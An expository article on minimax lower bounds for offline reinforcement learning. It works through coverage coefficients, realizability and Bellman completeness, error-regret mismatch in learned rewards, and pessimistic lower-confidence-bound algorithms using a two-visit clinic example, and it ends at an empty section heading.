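# Minimax lower bounds for offline reinforcement learning without sufficient coverage

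## What it means to learn a policy from fixed data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions in sequence, where each action earns a reward and also affects later situations. In its best-known form, online reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes what happens and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must work out a rule for acting from a fixed dataset that some other decision-maker produced earlier, and it cannot collect more data. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, name adaptive clinical trials and online education among the natural applications. In these settings the environment includes patients or students, who are hard to simulate accurately and whom a bad experiment can harm.

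How good a policy the learner can find depends on what the dataset contains. A minimax lower bound is a theorem that, for every algorithm, there is some problem on which it does badly when the data or the learner's prior knowledge fall short in a specified way. The question of what can be learned from fixed data also arises for language models, because developers often fit a reward function to a fixed set of human judgements and then train the model to score well on it.

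### A clinic with two visits

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action.

In this example, a clinic sees each patient twice. Every patient starts in the state *first visit*, where the doctor either treats or waits. A treated patient comes back *improved* with probability 0.8 and *unimproved* with probability 0.2. If the doctor waits, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The first visit earns no reward. At the second visit, the doctor again treats or waits, and the episode ends. Waiting with an improved patient earns 0.9, and treating an unimproved one earns 0.4. Treating an improved patient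 or waiting with an unimproved one earns nothing.

A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state, and its return $J(\pi)$ is its average total reward. The best policy, $\pi^\star$, treats at the first visit, then waits with improved patients and treats the others. Its return is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$. A policy that always waits has a return of $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. Regret, which many papers call suboptimality, is $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the algorithm outputs. An algorithm that outputs "always wait" therefore has a regret of 0.44.

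The clinic has a horizon of $H = 2$ steps. In much of the literature, the process instead runs forever and the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Then $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the horizon, which is 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

The theory also relies heavily on the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. $Q^\star$ is the Q-function of the best policy. At the first visit, $Q^\star$ is 0.80 for treating and 0.60 for waiting. Under the always-wait policy, the value of treating first is only 0.72, because that policy then gives no further treatment to the fifth of patients who have not improved. A learner that has $Q^\star$ can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

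### Transitions, trajectories and coverage

In most of the theory, the dataset consists of $n$ transitions $(s, a, r, s')$. Each state-action pair comes independently from a data distribution $\mu$, and the MDP then produces the reward and the next state. A trajectory records a whole episode, such as (first visit, treat, 0, improved, wait, 0.9). Splitting it gives two transitions, (first visit, treat, 0, improved) and (improved, wait, 0.9, end), but loses the fact that both concern the same patient. Jiang and Xie treat independence as a simplification, since transitions from one trajectory depend on each other.

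In the clinic, losing the link between records does no harm, because there are only three states and, with enough records, the learner can estimate every probability and reward directly. With millions of states, a given state may appear in the data once or never, and then a record that ends in it cannot be joined to a record that begins there. Whole trajectories can then carry more information than separate records, which is why *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with $Q^\star$-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) states its lower bound separately for the two formats.

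To compare a policy with the data one needs its occupancy measure $d^\pi$, which is how often the policy visits each state-action pair. With a finite horizon this is the average over steps,

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Pr_\pi[s_h = s,\ a_h = a],$$

and with discounting it is $(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr_\pi[s_t = s, a_t = a]$. Both versions sum to one. The coverage coefficient of a policy is the largest ratio between its occupancy and the data distribution:

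$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

A pair that the policy visits and the data never contain makes the coefficient infinite. (Some papers, that of Liu and colleagues among them, let the occupancy sum to $H$ and divide by $H$ in the ratio, which gives the same number.)

Suppose the clinic's doctors treated one in four patients at the first visit and one in five at the second, regardless of the patient's state. Half the patients then come back improved, because $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5$.

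| State and action | Share of the data, $\mu$ | Occupancy under $\pi^\star$ | Ratio | Highest occupancy under any policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit, treat | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| First visit, wait | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Improved, wait | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Improved, treat | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Unimproved, treat | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Unimproved, wait | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

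The coefficient of the best policy is 4. It comes from the first visit, where $\pi^\star$ treats every patient and the doctors treated a quarter of them. A coefficient of 4 means that every state-action pair is at least a quarter as common in the data as it would be if $\pi^\star$ had generated the data.

All-policy coverage means that the coefficient is bounded for every policy. In the clinic example the bound is 8, reached by the policy that treats everybody at both visits. Single-policy coverage, which many papers call partial coverage, requires a bound for only one comparison policy, usually $\pi^\star$. If the doctors never treated an improved patient, the coefficient of $\pi^\star$ is still 4, but the all-policy coefficient is infinite, even though no sensible policy treats improved patients. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) criticizes the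 all-policy condition using a two-armed bandit, which has one state and two actions. If the data mostly show the good arm, choosing it should be easy, but the condition must also hold for policies that pull the bad arm. Methods that need only single-policy coverage generally use pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value over the possibilities consistent with the data.

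Papers also differ in which distribution they compare with $\mu$. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) require the bound to hold for the distribution at each time step, whereas the table averages over steps. This stricter requirement raises the clinic's all-policy figure from 8 to 16. Such a bound is usually called concentrability.

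All of these definitions measure coverage of state-action pairs. Requiring coverage of whole action sequences would be much stricter, as Jiang and Xie illustrate with a process that has one state and two actions, and data in which the actions are chosen uniformly at random. A policy that always takes the first action has a coverage coefficient of 2 at any horizon. But its 20-step trajectory has probability $2^{-20}$ under the data policy, so the ratio of trajectory probabilities is over a million, even though a modest dataset contains all there is to know about the problem.

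### What the learner assumes about the value function

A table of estimates works for three states, but not when the states are medical histories or paragraphs of text. The learner therefore searches a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate functions, such as those a given neural network architecture can express. Realizability is the assumption that the true function is in $\mathcal F$.

The assumption that the function class contains the true function varies with which function is meant. For value functions, the weakest common version requires only $Q^\star \in \mathcal F$. A much stronger version requires $Q^\pi \in \mathcal F$ for every policy $\pi$. In the clinic example, $\mathcal F$ must then contain a two-parameter family, because the value of treating at the first visit is $0.72p + 0.08q$ under a policy that waits with improved patients with probability $p$ and treats unimproved ones with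 probability $q$. When the learner fits rewards, the matching assumption is that the class of reward functions contains the true one.

Supervised learning can usually make do with realizability. Analyses of offline reinforcement learning often add Bellman completeness, which concerns the one-step Bellman update

$$(\mathcal T f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb E_{s' \sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\Big].$$

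The Bellman update $\mathcal T$ takes a guess $f$ about values and recomputes each value as the true reward plus the discounted guess at the next state. $Q^\star$ is the only guess the update leaves unchanged. A class $\mathcal F$ is complete if the update of every member is also a member or, in a looser form, if all the updates lie in a second helper class $\mathcal G$. The standard algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, needs completeness because it approximates each update by regression. It takes a current guess $f$, gives each record the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} f(s',a')$, fits a new member of $\mathcal F$ to these targets by least squares, and repeats. The targets at a given pair $(s,a)$ have expected value $(\mathcal T f)(s,a)$, so if $\mathcal T f$ lies outside the class, the regression cannot represent it exactly.

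The clinic example, with $\gamma = 1$, shows how a class can be realizable but not complete. Let $f$ agree with $Q^\star$ everywhere except that it values treating an unimproved patient at 0.6 instead of the true 0.4. The class $\{Q^\star, f\}$ is realizable because it contains $Q^\star$. Applying $\mathcal T$ to $f$ corrects the second-visit values but carries the old error back to the first visit, where treating becomes $0.72 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.84$ and waiting becomes $0.36 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.72$. Neither function in the class has these values, so the class is not complete. Adding $\mathcal T f$ makes it complete, because applying $\mathcal T$ again gives $Q^\star$. The original class's incompleteness does no harm here, because least squares with $f$ as the current guess would pick $Q^\star$, which fits the second-visit records better, but this is not guaranteed in a larger class.

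The class $\{Q^\star\}$ was complete on its own, and adding a function made it incomplete. As Chen and Jiang point out, enlarging a class can break completeness but never realizability. This makes completeness an awkward assumption, since the usual remedy for a poor fit is a richer class. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) calls the condition very restrictive and unlikely to hold in practice, "but seemingly necessary". The difficulty arises only when there is more than one decision. A one-step problem has no next state, so the update of any $f$ is the reward function $R$, and any class that contains $R$ is complete.

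### How to read a minimax lower bound

Fix a sample size $n$ and a family $\mathcal M$ of problems that all satisfy the stated assumptions. A minimax lower bound has the form

$$\min_{\text{algorithms}}\ \max_{M \in \mathcal M}\ \mathbb E\big[J_M(\pi_M^\star) - J_M(\hat\pi)\big] \ \ge\ \varepsilon,$$

where the expectation runs over the random dataset and any randomness in the algorithm. The order matters. First comes any algorithm at all, and then some problem in the family on which it has regret of at least $\varepsilon$. The bad problem may be a different one for each algorithm. It could hardly be otherwise, since for any single problem there is an algorithm that ignores the data and prints the best policy for that problem.

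The simplest proof of such a bound uses two problems. Suppose their datasets have the same distribution, but no policy is good for both, so every policy's regrets on the two problems add up to at least $g$. An algorithm chooses each policy with the same probability on both problems, so its expected regret averaged over the two is at least $g/2$, and its expected regret on the worse one is at least as large. If the dataset distributions differ slightly, the argument still works as long as $n$ is too small to tell them apart, which is why the bounds depend on sample size. For larger families of problems, proofs often draw the problem at random and bound the average regret from below, which also bounds the maximum.

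Foster and colleagues call an algorithm sample-efficient if the number of samples it needs for regret $\varepsilon$ is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, the coverage coefficient and $\log|\mathcal F|$. They deliberately leave out the number of states. The $\log|\mathcal F|$ term is the usual statistical dependence on the number of candidate functions, and it grows slowly, from about 7 for a thousand functions to about 14 for a million. For linear functions of $d$ features, $d$ replaces $\log|\mathcal F|$. A lower bound that grows with even a small power of the number of states rules out sample efficiency, because the state space can grow without limit while the other quantities stay fixed. A lower bound exponential in the horizon also rules it out.

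An exponential lower bound is evidence that realizability is insufficient only if the quantities on the list stay small in the hard family. If every available data distribution has a coverage coefficient exponential in the horizon, the bound shows only that poor coverage makes learning hard. Chen and Jiang note that even a successful bound would establish only that some further condition is needed, and that completeness is one candidate among several.

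Such bounds are information-theoretic, so they apply to every function from datasets to policies, including those too slow to compute in practice and those designed with full knowledge of the family $\mathcal M$. Most older negative results are about particular algorithms. For example, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), whose result Jiang and Xie restate, showed that the fitted-Q method for evaluating a policy can diverge even with infinite data, exact least squares and a one-parameter class that contains the true Q-function.

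This happens even in a process with two states and one action. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the true value is zero everywhere. The class contains the functions with value $\theta$ in state 1 and $2\theta$ in state 2, which includes the true value function at $\theta = 0$. If half the data come from each state, one round of regression replaces $\theta$ by $\tfrac{6}{5}\gamma\theta$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ that is $1.14\,\theta$, so starting from $\theta = 1$, fifty rounds increase $\theta$ to about 700.

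The data here are adequate, with a coverage coefficient of at most 2. Least-squares temporal difference learning solves the problem using the same records. It looks directly for the value of $\theta$ that a round of regression would leave unchanged, and finds $\theta = 0$. So the divergence comes from repeated regression and does not show that the problem itself is hard. For that reason, Chen and Jiang judged the long record of such counterexamples insufficient and called for information-theoretic bounds.

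### Fitting a reward first and a policy second

So far the dataset has contained the rewards. In many applications nobody can write the reward down, and the learner has to infer it. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides it into two parts. In the first, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices, commonly under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

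$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

for a prompt $x$ and a reward function $r$. In the second part the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a high learned reward, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the model's starting point. If one treats the prompt as the state and the complete answer as the action, this is a problem with a single step. RLHF is offline when the comparisons are all in hand beforehand, and online when the developer can keep collecting them.

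*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces the method to Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents for Atari games and robotics on pairwise human preferences in 2017, and to Ouyang and colleagues, who scaled it up to the language model InstructGPT in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "direct alignment algorithms", which optimize a policy from the comparisons without first training a separate reward model.

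The natural test of a reward model is its error on data like its training data. Here, error means the average squared difference between the learned and true reward under the data distribution, $\mathbb E_\mu[(\hat r - r)^2]$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) instead uses the variance of the difference, which ignores a constant offset. This suits comparisons, because adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change the predicted choice.

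A policy optimized against a learned reward can have high regret even when that reward has low error on the data distribution. This is called an error–regret mismatch. Suppose the clinic's doctors treated only one improved patient in 250, so that this state-action pair makes up 0.1% of the records. A dataset of 500 records would more likely than not contain no example of it. Let the learned reward be 1 for treating an improved patient, where the true reward is 0, and exactly right everywhere else. The reward-model error is then 0.001. The policy that maximizes the learned reward treats everyone at both visits. Its return is 0.88 under the learned reward but 0.08 under the true reward, so its regret is 0.72 out of a possible 0.80.

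The damage comes from the data's poor coverage of the policy that the optimization selected. That policy's coverage coefficient is $0.4/0.001 = 400$, while that of $\pi^\star$ is still 4. A mistake on a pair that makes up only 0.1% of the data distribution adds little to the average error under that distribution, but the same pair makes up 40% of what the new policy does.

Work on language models uses a related term, overoptimization. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes it as the gap between the score from the optimized reward model and the score from a separate reference model held out of training. With the true reward as the reference, the clinic's gap would be $0.88 - 0.08 = 0.80$. This is close to the regret, but regret compares the policy with the best one available.

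A single mismatch like this is a counterexample only to learners that maximize the fitted reward as if it were equally reliable everywhere. A learner that lowered its estimate for the rare pair would have continued waiting with improved patients and kept the full 0.80. Proving that every method fails on some clinic requires a family of clinics with similar records but conflicting best policies.

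## Actions the data rarely or never show

The smallest family of this kind has one state, two actions and two possible worlds. Action $a$ always gives a reward of 1/2. Action $b$ gives a reward of 1 or 0, with mean $1/2+\Delta$ in the good world and $1/2-\Delta$ in the bad one. Each of the $n$ records independently contains $b$ with probability $1/C$, where $C \ge 2$, and otherwise contains $a$. For example, $b$ could be a new treatment that the clinic's doctors have tried on one patient in a hundred ($C = 100$). The learner may know everything except which world produced the records.

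The usual assumptions about the function class hold here. If the learner searches a class of two reward functions, one for each world, the class contains the true function and is complete because the problem has a single step. Single-policy coverage also holds. The best action in the good world is $b$, with a coverage coefficient of exactly $C$, and the best action in the bad world is $a$, with a coefficient of $C/(C-1)$, which is no larger than $C$.

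### Regret with one rare action

Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the probabilities that an algorithm outputs $b$ in the good and the bad world. Its regret is $\Delta(1-p_+)$ in the good world and $\Delta p_-$ in the bad one, and the two add up to

$$\Delta\big(1-(p_+-p_-)\big)\ \ge\ \Delta\,(1-\mathrm{TV}).$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two dataset distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two worlds. The output depends only on the dataset and the algorithm's own randomness, so $p_+-p_-$ is at most TV. The larger of the two regrets is therefore at least $\Delta(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$.

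The usual way to bound TV goes through relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, which adds up over independent records. A record of $a$ looks the same in both worlds and contributes nothing. A record of $b$ contributes $2\Delta\ln\frac{1+2\Delta}{1-2\Delta}$, which is at most $9\Delta^2$ when $\Delta \le 1/4$. Since each record shows $b$ with probability $1/C$, the whole dataset has a relative entropy of at most $9n\Delta^2/C$. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half that amount, so

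$$\mathrm{TV}\ \le\ \Delta\sqrt{\frac{9n}{2C}}.$$

Any $\Delta$ up to 1/4 gives a valid bound. A large $\Delta$ makes a wrong choice costly but easy to avoid, and a small one makes it cheap but hard to avoid. With $\Delta=\sqrt{C/(18n)}$, TV is at most 1/2, and on one of the two worlds

$$\text{regret}\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta}{4}\ =\ \frac{1}{12\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}\ \approx\ 0.059\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}.$$

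The calculation needs $n\ge 8C/9$, which keeps $\Delta$ below 1/4.

With $n=10{,}000$ and $C=100$, the data contain about 100 records of $b$, and $\Delta$ is 0.024. On average, about 52 of the 100 succeed in the good world and about 48 in the bad one, with a standard deviation of 5. The lower bound on regret is 0.0059, which is somewhat too low because Pinsker's inequality is loose. The best rule for these two worlds chooses $b$ when more than half of its records are successes, and a normal approximation puts that rule's regret at about 0.0085 for the least favourable $\Delta$. The other 9,900 records don't help distinguish the worlds, because $a$ gives the same reward in both. If the 10,000 records were split evenly between the actions, the bound would fall to 0.0008. If $b$ still made up only one record in a hundred, it would take 500,000 records to lower the bound that far.

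If $b$ never appears, the two datasets have the same distribution and TV is zero. Then $\Delta$ can be as large as 1/2, so that $b$ always gives reward 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad one. Every algorithm therefore has regret of at least 1/4 in one of the two worlds, for any $n$, even with infinite data. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 achieves exactly 1/4. An algorithm that always avoids the unseen action has no regret in the bad world but a regret of 1/2 in the good one.

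Regret also has a constant lower bound when $b$ has a positive share but the dataset is small. For $n\le C$, the probability that $b$ never appears in the data is $(1-1/C)^n$, which is at least 1/4, and the same choice of $\Delta$ gives a regret of at least 1/16. Together, the two cases give a lower bound of order $\min(1,\sqrt{C/n})$. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove a bound of this form for the family of all bandit problems in which the best action makes up at least a fraction $1/C$ of the data, for $C\ge 2$.

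The argument fails below $C=2$ because the best action then makes up more than half of the data, so the family contains no second world in which the rarer action is best. A learner that knows this can ignore the rewards and pick the most frequent action. With $C=1.5$ and 200 records, the guarantee of Rashidinejad and colleagues puts this rule's expected regret below 0.00001. The rule imitates whoever produced the data, so it is only as reliable as the learner's knowledge that this person usually chose well.

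### More states and more steps

Now suppose there are $S$ equally likely starting states, each with its own choice between two actions. Each state receives about $n/S$ records, of which $n/(SC)$ show the rare action. The gap that the learner cannot detect grows to the order of $\sqrt{SC/n}$ in every state, and so does the average regret. Reducing the regret to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $SC/\varepsilon^2$ records.

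Having several states also removes most of the benefit of a coefficient near 1. Suppose $C=1.1$. The data may then follow the best policy for 90% of patients and, for the remaining 10%, show the best and the worse action equally often. For that 10%, the better action can't be identified by how often it appears, so the two-world argument applies. With $S$ types of patient, the argument gives regret of order $\sqrt{S(C-1)/n}$. Types too rare to appear in the data add a further loss of order $S/n$. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the sum of these two terms is the minimax rate for single-step problems with at least two states, up to logarithmic factors.

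With several steps, an error in one transition probability can affect many later rewards. Consider a state that pays 1 per step, where the chosen action keeps the patient there with probability $p$ and otherwise sends the patient to a state that pays nothing from then on. The value is $1/(1-\gamma p)$. When $1-p$ is about as small as $1-\gamma$, changing $p$ by $\delta$ changes the value by an amount of order $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. Departures are rare, so $m$ records determine $p$ to within about $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)/m}$. Multiplying the two gives an undetectable difference in value of order $1/\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^3m}$, and with $m=n/(SC)$ records per choice the learner needs

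$$n\ \approx\ \frac{SC}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves a lower bound with exactly these powers. If the dataset has fewer records than a constant times this number, every algorithm has regret above $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1/8 on one of two processes. *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) covers processes that end after $H$ steps. The table shows the main rates for tabular problems, where the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state and action. It omits constants and logarithms and assumes $C \ge 2$.

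| Source | Setting | Amount of data that suffices | Amount that every algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | Discounted, counting transitions | $SC/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Li and colleagues | Discounted, counting transitions | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Xie and colleagues | $H$ steps, counting episodes | $H^3SC/\varepsilon^2$ for $\varepsilon\le H^{-2.5}$ | $H^3S\min(C,A)/\varepsilon^2$, even with online play |
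| Li and colleagues | $H$ steps, counting episodes | $H^3SC/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SC/\varepsilon^2$ |

The horizon factors are easy to misread because some results count episodes and others count transitions. An episode contains $H$ transitions, so $H^3$ episodes are $H^4$ transitions, which is how Li and colleagues state their result in the abstract. That is one power more than in the discounted setting, because the episodic papers let the transition probabilities change from step to step and the learner has to estimate $H$ separate tables. The horizon factor also depends on how $\varepsilon$ is scaled. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so the return can be as high as $H$. For a regret equal to a fixed fraction $e$ of that maximum, $\varepsilon=eH$ and the requirement shrinks to $HSC/e^2$ episodes.

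Xie and colleagues reach the optimal rate only for $\varepsilon\le H^{-2.5}$. With ten steps, that means a regret below 0.0032 when returns run up to 10. Li and colleagues calculate that this requires a dataset of order $H^9SC$, or a billion times $SC$. Their own paper removes the restriction, and its upper and lower bounds match in their powers of $S$, $C$, $\varepsilon$ and the horizon. The constants still differ widely. In the discounted case, the explicit constants are about 3 million for the upper bound and 1/25,088 for the lower, a ratio of about 76 billion before including the logarithmic factor. Li and colleagues call these constants conservative.

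It also replaces $C$ with a slightly smaller quantity, which caps the policy's occupancy of any state-action pair at $1/S$. If we compare policy and data separately at each visit in the clinic, the cap lowers the best policy's coefficient from 4 to 2, because the first visit, which every patient makes, no longer sets the maximum. The cap makes sense because the dataset must be large enough for $S$ states in any case, so a state where the policy spends most of its time doesn't need a proportional share of the data.

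The lower bound in *Policy Finetuning* applies to a stronger learner, which knows the data policy and can play new episodes. The construction consists of $HS$ separate choices among $A$ actions. The best action is always one of the first $K=\min(C,A)$, and the data policy picks uniformly among those $K$. Knowing that policy narrows the search to $K$ candidates but does not reveal which is best, so even an online learner has to try them all. In the two-action example, however, $C=100$ but $A=2$, and an online learner that could spend all 10,000 trials on $b$ would face a lower bound ten times smaller.

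### Data policies fixed without knowledge of the problem

These rates take the coverage coefficient as given. With many steps, the coefficient can be very large even under a sensible data policy chosen beforehand, such as one that picks actions at random.

Under any data policy, each state has at least one action that the policy takes with probability at most $1/A$. The lower bound uses a chain of $k$ states in which only this rare action leads to the next state. Every other action gives a reward of 1/2 and ends the chain in a final state with no further reward. In the last state of the chain, the rare action gives a reward of 1 or 0, with mean $1/2+\Delta$ or $1/2-\Delta$. An episode reaches this reward with probability at most $A^{-k}$, so this is the two-action problem with $C=A^k$ or more, and a regret of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $A^k/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The chain uses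 $k$ steps and $k+1$ states, so $k$ can be as large as $\min(S-1,H)$. With four actions, ten steps and eleven states, at most about one episode in a million is informative.

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that $A^{\min(S-1,H)}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are necessary even with the best data policy fixed in advance. They also show that, up to polynomial factors, this many suffice both for an algorithm that trusts its estimates and for a pessimistic one. Because the exponent is the smaller of $S-1$ and $H$, the problem stays manageable if there are few states or few steps. With discounting, the horizon in the exponent is about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\ln(1/\gamma)$, which is 229 steps for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. If the criterion is long-run average reward per step, no finite sample is enough.

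Earlier lower bounds did not settle this, because in their hard cases an adversary chooses the data policy along with the problem. Xiao and colleagues let the learner choose the data policy, but only before seeing any data. Collecting data with a near-optimal policy doesn't help either. In the chain, a policy that leaves at the first state earns 1/2, only $\Delta$ less than the best return in the good world, but its data never include the action in question.

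The difficulty is reaching the states. If the planner could start the process in any state and try any action there, sampling all $SA$ state-action pairs equally often would keep the coverage coefficient at or below $SA$, and the rates in the table would be polynomial. Adaptive collection also avoids the exponential, because a learner that has found the way to the third state can return and explore from there. *Policy Finetuning* includes an intermediate case where the data policy covers the best policy only up to some step $h_\star$. Choosing actions uniformly at random after that step can give a coefficient as high as $A^{H-h_\star}$, but an algorithm that learns the earlier steps from data and explores the later ones online needs only polynomially many episodes.

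A small $C$ therefore results from how the data were collected, usually by someone competent. Xiao and colleagues observe that the benchmark datasets with the most promising results almost always come from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider this unrealistic and argue that it steers research towards algorithms, including pessimistic ones, that exploit such data.

### Choosing by the lower confidence bound

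When the data do cover a good action, there is a simple rule whose regret matches the lower bound in its dependence on $C$ and $n$. Suppose that for every action $i$ the learner has an estimate $\hat r_i$ of the true average reward $r_i$ and an uncertainty $u_i$ such that $|\hat r_i-r_i|\le u_i$. The pessimistic rule picks the action $\hat\imath$ with the highest lower confidence bound, $\hat r_i-u_i$. For any comparison action $c$,

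$$r_c-r_{\hat\imath}\ \le\ r_c-(\hat r_{\hat\imath}-u_{\hat\imath})\ \le\ r_c-(\hat r_c-u_c)\ \le\ 2u_c.$$

The first inequality holds because the true reward of the chosen action is at least its lower bound. The second holds because $\hat\imath$ has the highest lower bound, so replacing that bound with the one for $c$ cannot make the right-hand side smaller. The third follows from the definition of $u_c$. The final bound depends on the uncertainty of $c$ but not on that of any other action, including the chosen one.

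A greedy rule picks the action $g$ with the highest estimate. The same steps give

$$r_c-r_g\ \le\ (\hat r_c+u_c)-(\hat r_g-u_g)\ \le\ u_c+u_g,$$

so its regret also depends on how uncertain the estimate for $g$ is. Nothing keeps $u_g$ small. In fact a poorly observed action is more likely to have an estimate far above its true value, and the greedy rule selects for high estimates. An optimistic rule, which picks the action $o$ with the highest upper bound $\hat r_i+u_i$, has a regret of up to $2u_o$ and often prefers actions because they are uncertain.

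For rewards between 0 and 1 and $k$ actions, Hoeffding's inequality allows $u_i=\sqrt{\ln(2k/\delta)/(2N_i)}$, where $N_i$ is the number of records of action $i$ and $\delta$ is the probability that any interval fails. If the best action makes up a fraction $1/C$ of the $n$ records, its $N_i$ is about $n/C$, and the guarantee $2u_c$ is of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this in expectation. The rule can be applied without knowing $C$, and its guarantee holds relative to every action the data cover. If the best treatment is almost absent from the data but a common one is only 0.02 worse, the regret is at most 0.02 plus twice the uncertainty of the common one.

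The pessimistic rule differs most from greedy choice when there are many rare actions. Suppose 91% of 10,000 records show an action whose reward is always 1/2. The remaining 900 records fall at random on 900 other actions, each of which gives reward 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. About 83 of these actions will have exactly one record, with reward 1, so their estimated reward is 1. Greedy choice picks an action with an estimate of 1 and loses 1/4 in expected reward. With $\delta=0.05$, the lower bound is about 0.476 for the common action and $-1.29$ for an action with a single success, so the pessimistic rule correctly picks the common action. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a similar example to show that greedy choice can have constant regret even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the data.

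Pessimism extends to many steps if the learner subtracts the uncertainty at every update. The algorithm VI-LCB, short for value iteration with lower confidence bounds, estimates the transition probabilities $\hat P$ by counting and then repeats

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\max\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat V(s')\big]-u(s,a),\ 0\Big\},\qquad \hat V(s)=\max_a\hat Q(s,a).$$

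Suppose that $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the error that comes from using $\hat P$ instead of $P$. Then $\hat V$ never exceeds the true value of the policy that the algorithm outputs. How far it lies below the optimal value $V^\star$ follows from the recursion

$$V^\star(s)-\hat V(s)\ \le\ 2u(s,\pi^\star(s))+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,\pi^\star(s))}\big[V^\star(s')-\hat V(s')\big].$$

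Applying it over and over along the path of the best policy gives

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi^\star}(s,a)\,u(s,a).$$

As in the bandit, the bound depends only on uncertainty at the state-action pairs the comparison policy visits, weighted by how often it visits each one. The argument requires little beyond valid confidence bounds, so later work could adapt it to classes of $Q$-functions and to learned rewards.

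The horizon factors in the table follow from the choice of $u$. Values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a Hoeffding-type uncertainty is about $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{1/N(s,a)}$, with $N(s,a)$ at least about $n\,d^{\pi^\star}(s,a)/C$. Summing this over the states gives regret of order $\sqrt{SC/((1-\gamma)^4n)}$, so the required sample size grows with the fourth power of the horizon. Rashidinejad and colleagues get a fifth power because their analysis uses a fresh portion of the data in each of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, which keeps $\hat V$ independent of the records used to update it but leaves fewer records per round. Li and colleagues reuse all the data in every round and handle the dependence with a more delicate proof, which removes one power.

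They remove another power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ by basing $u$ on the estimated variance of the next state's value. Over a whole run, these variances, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the return, so the typical variance per step is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. This leaves a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which matches the lower bound. The algorithm can then find a good policy with far fewer records than the $S^2A$ entries in the transition table, even though that is much too little data to estimate the process as a whole.

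Slightly earlier, *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* built caution into the Bellman update and showed that, in certain settings, the resulting policy is close to the best one within the part of the problem that the data cover.

### What the worst case cannot rank

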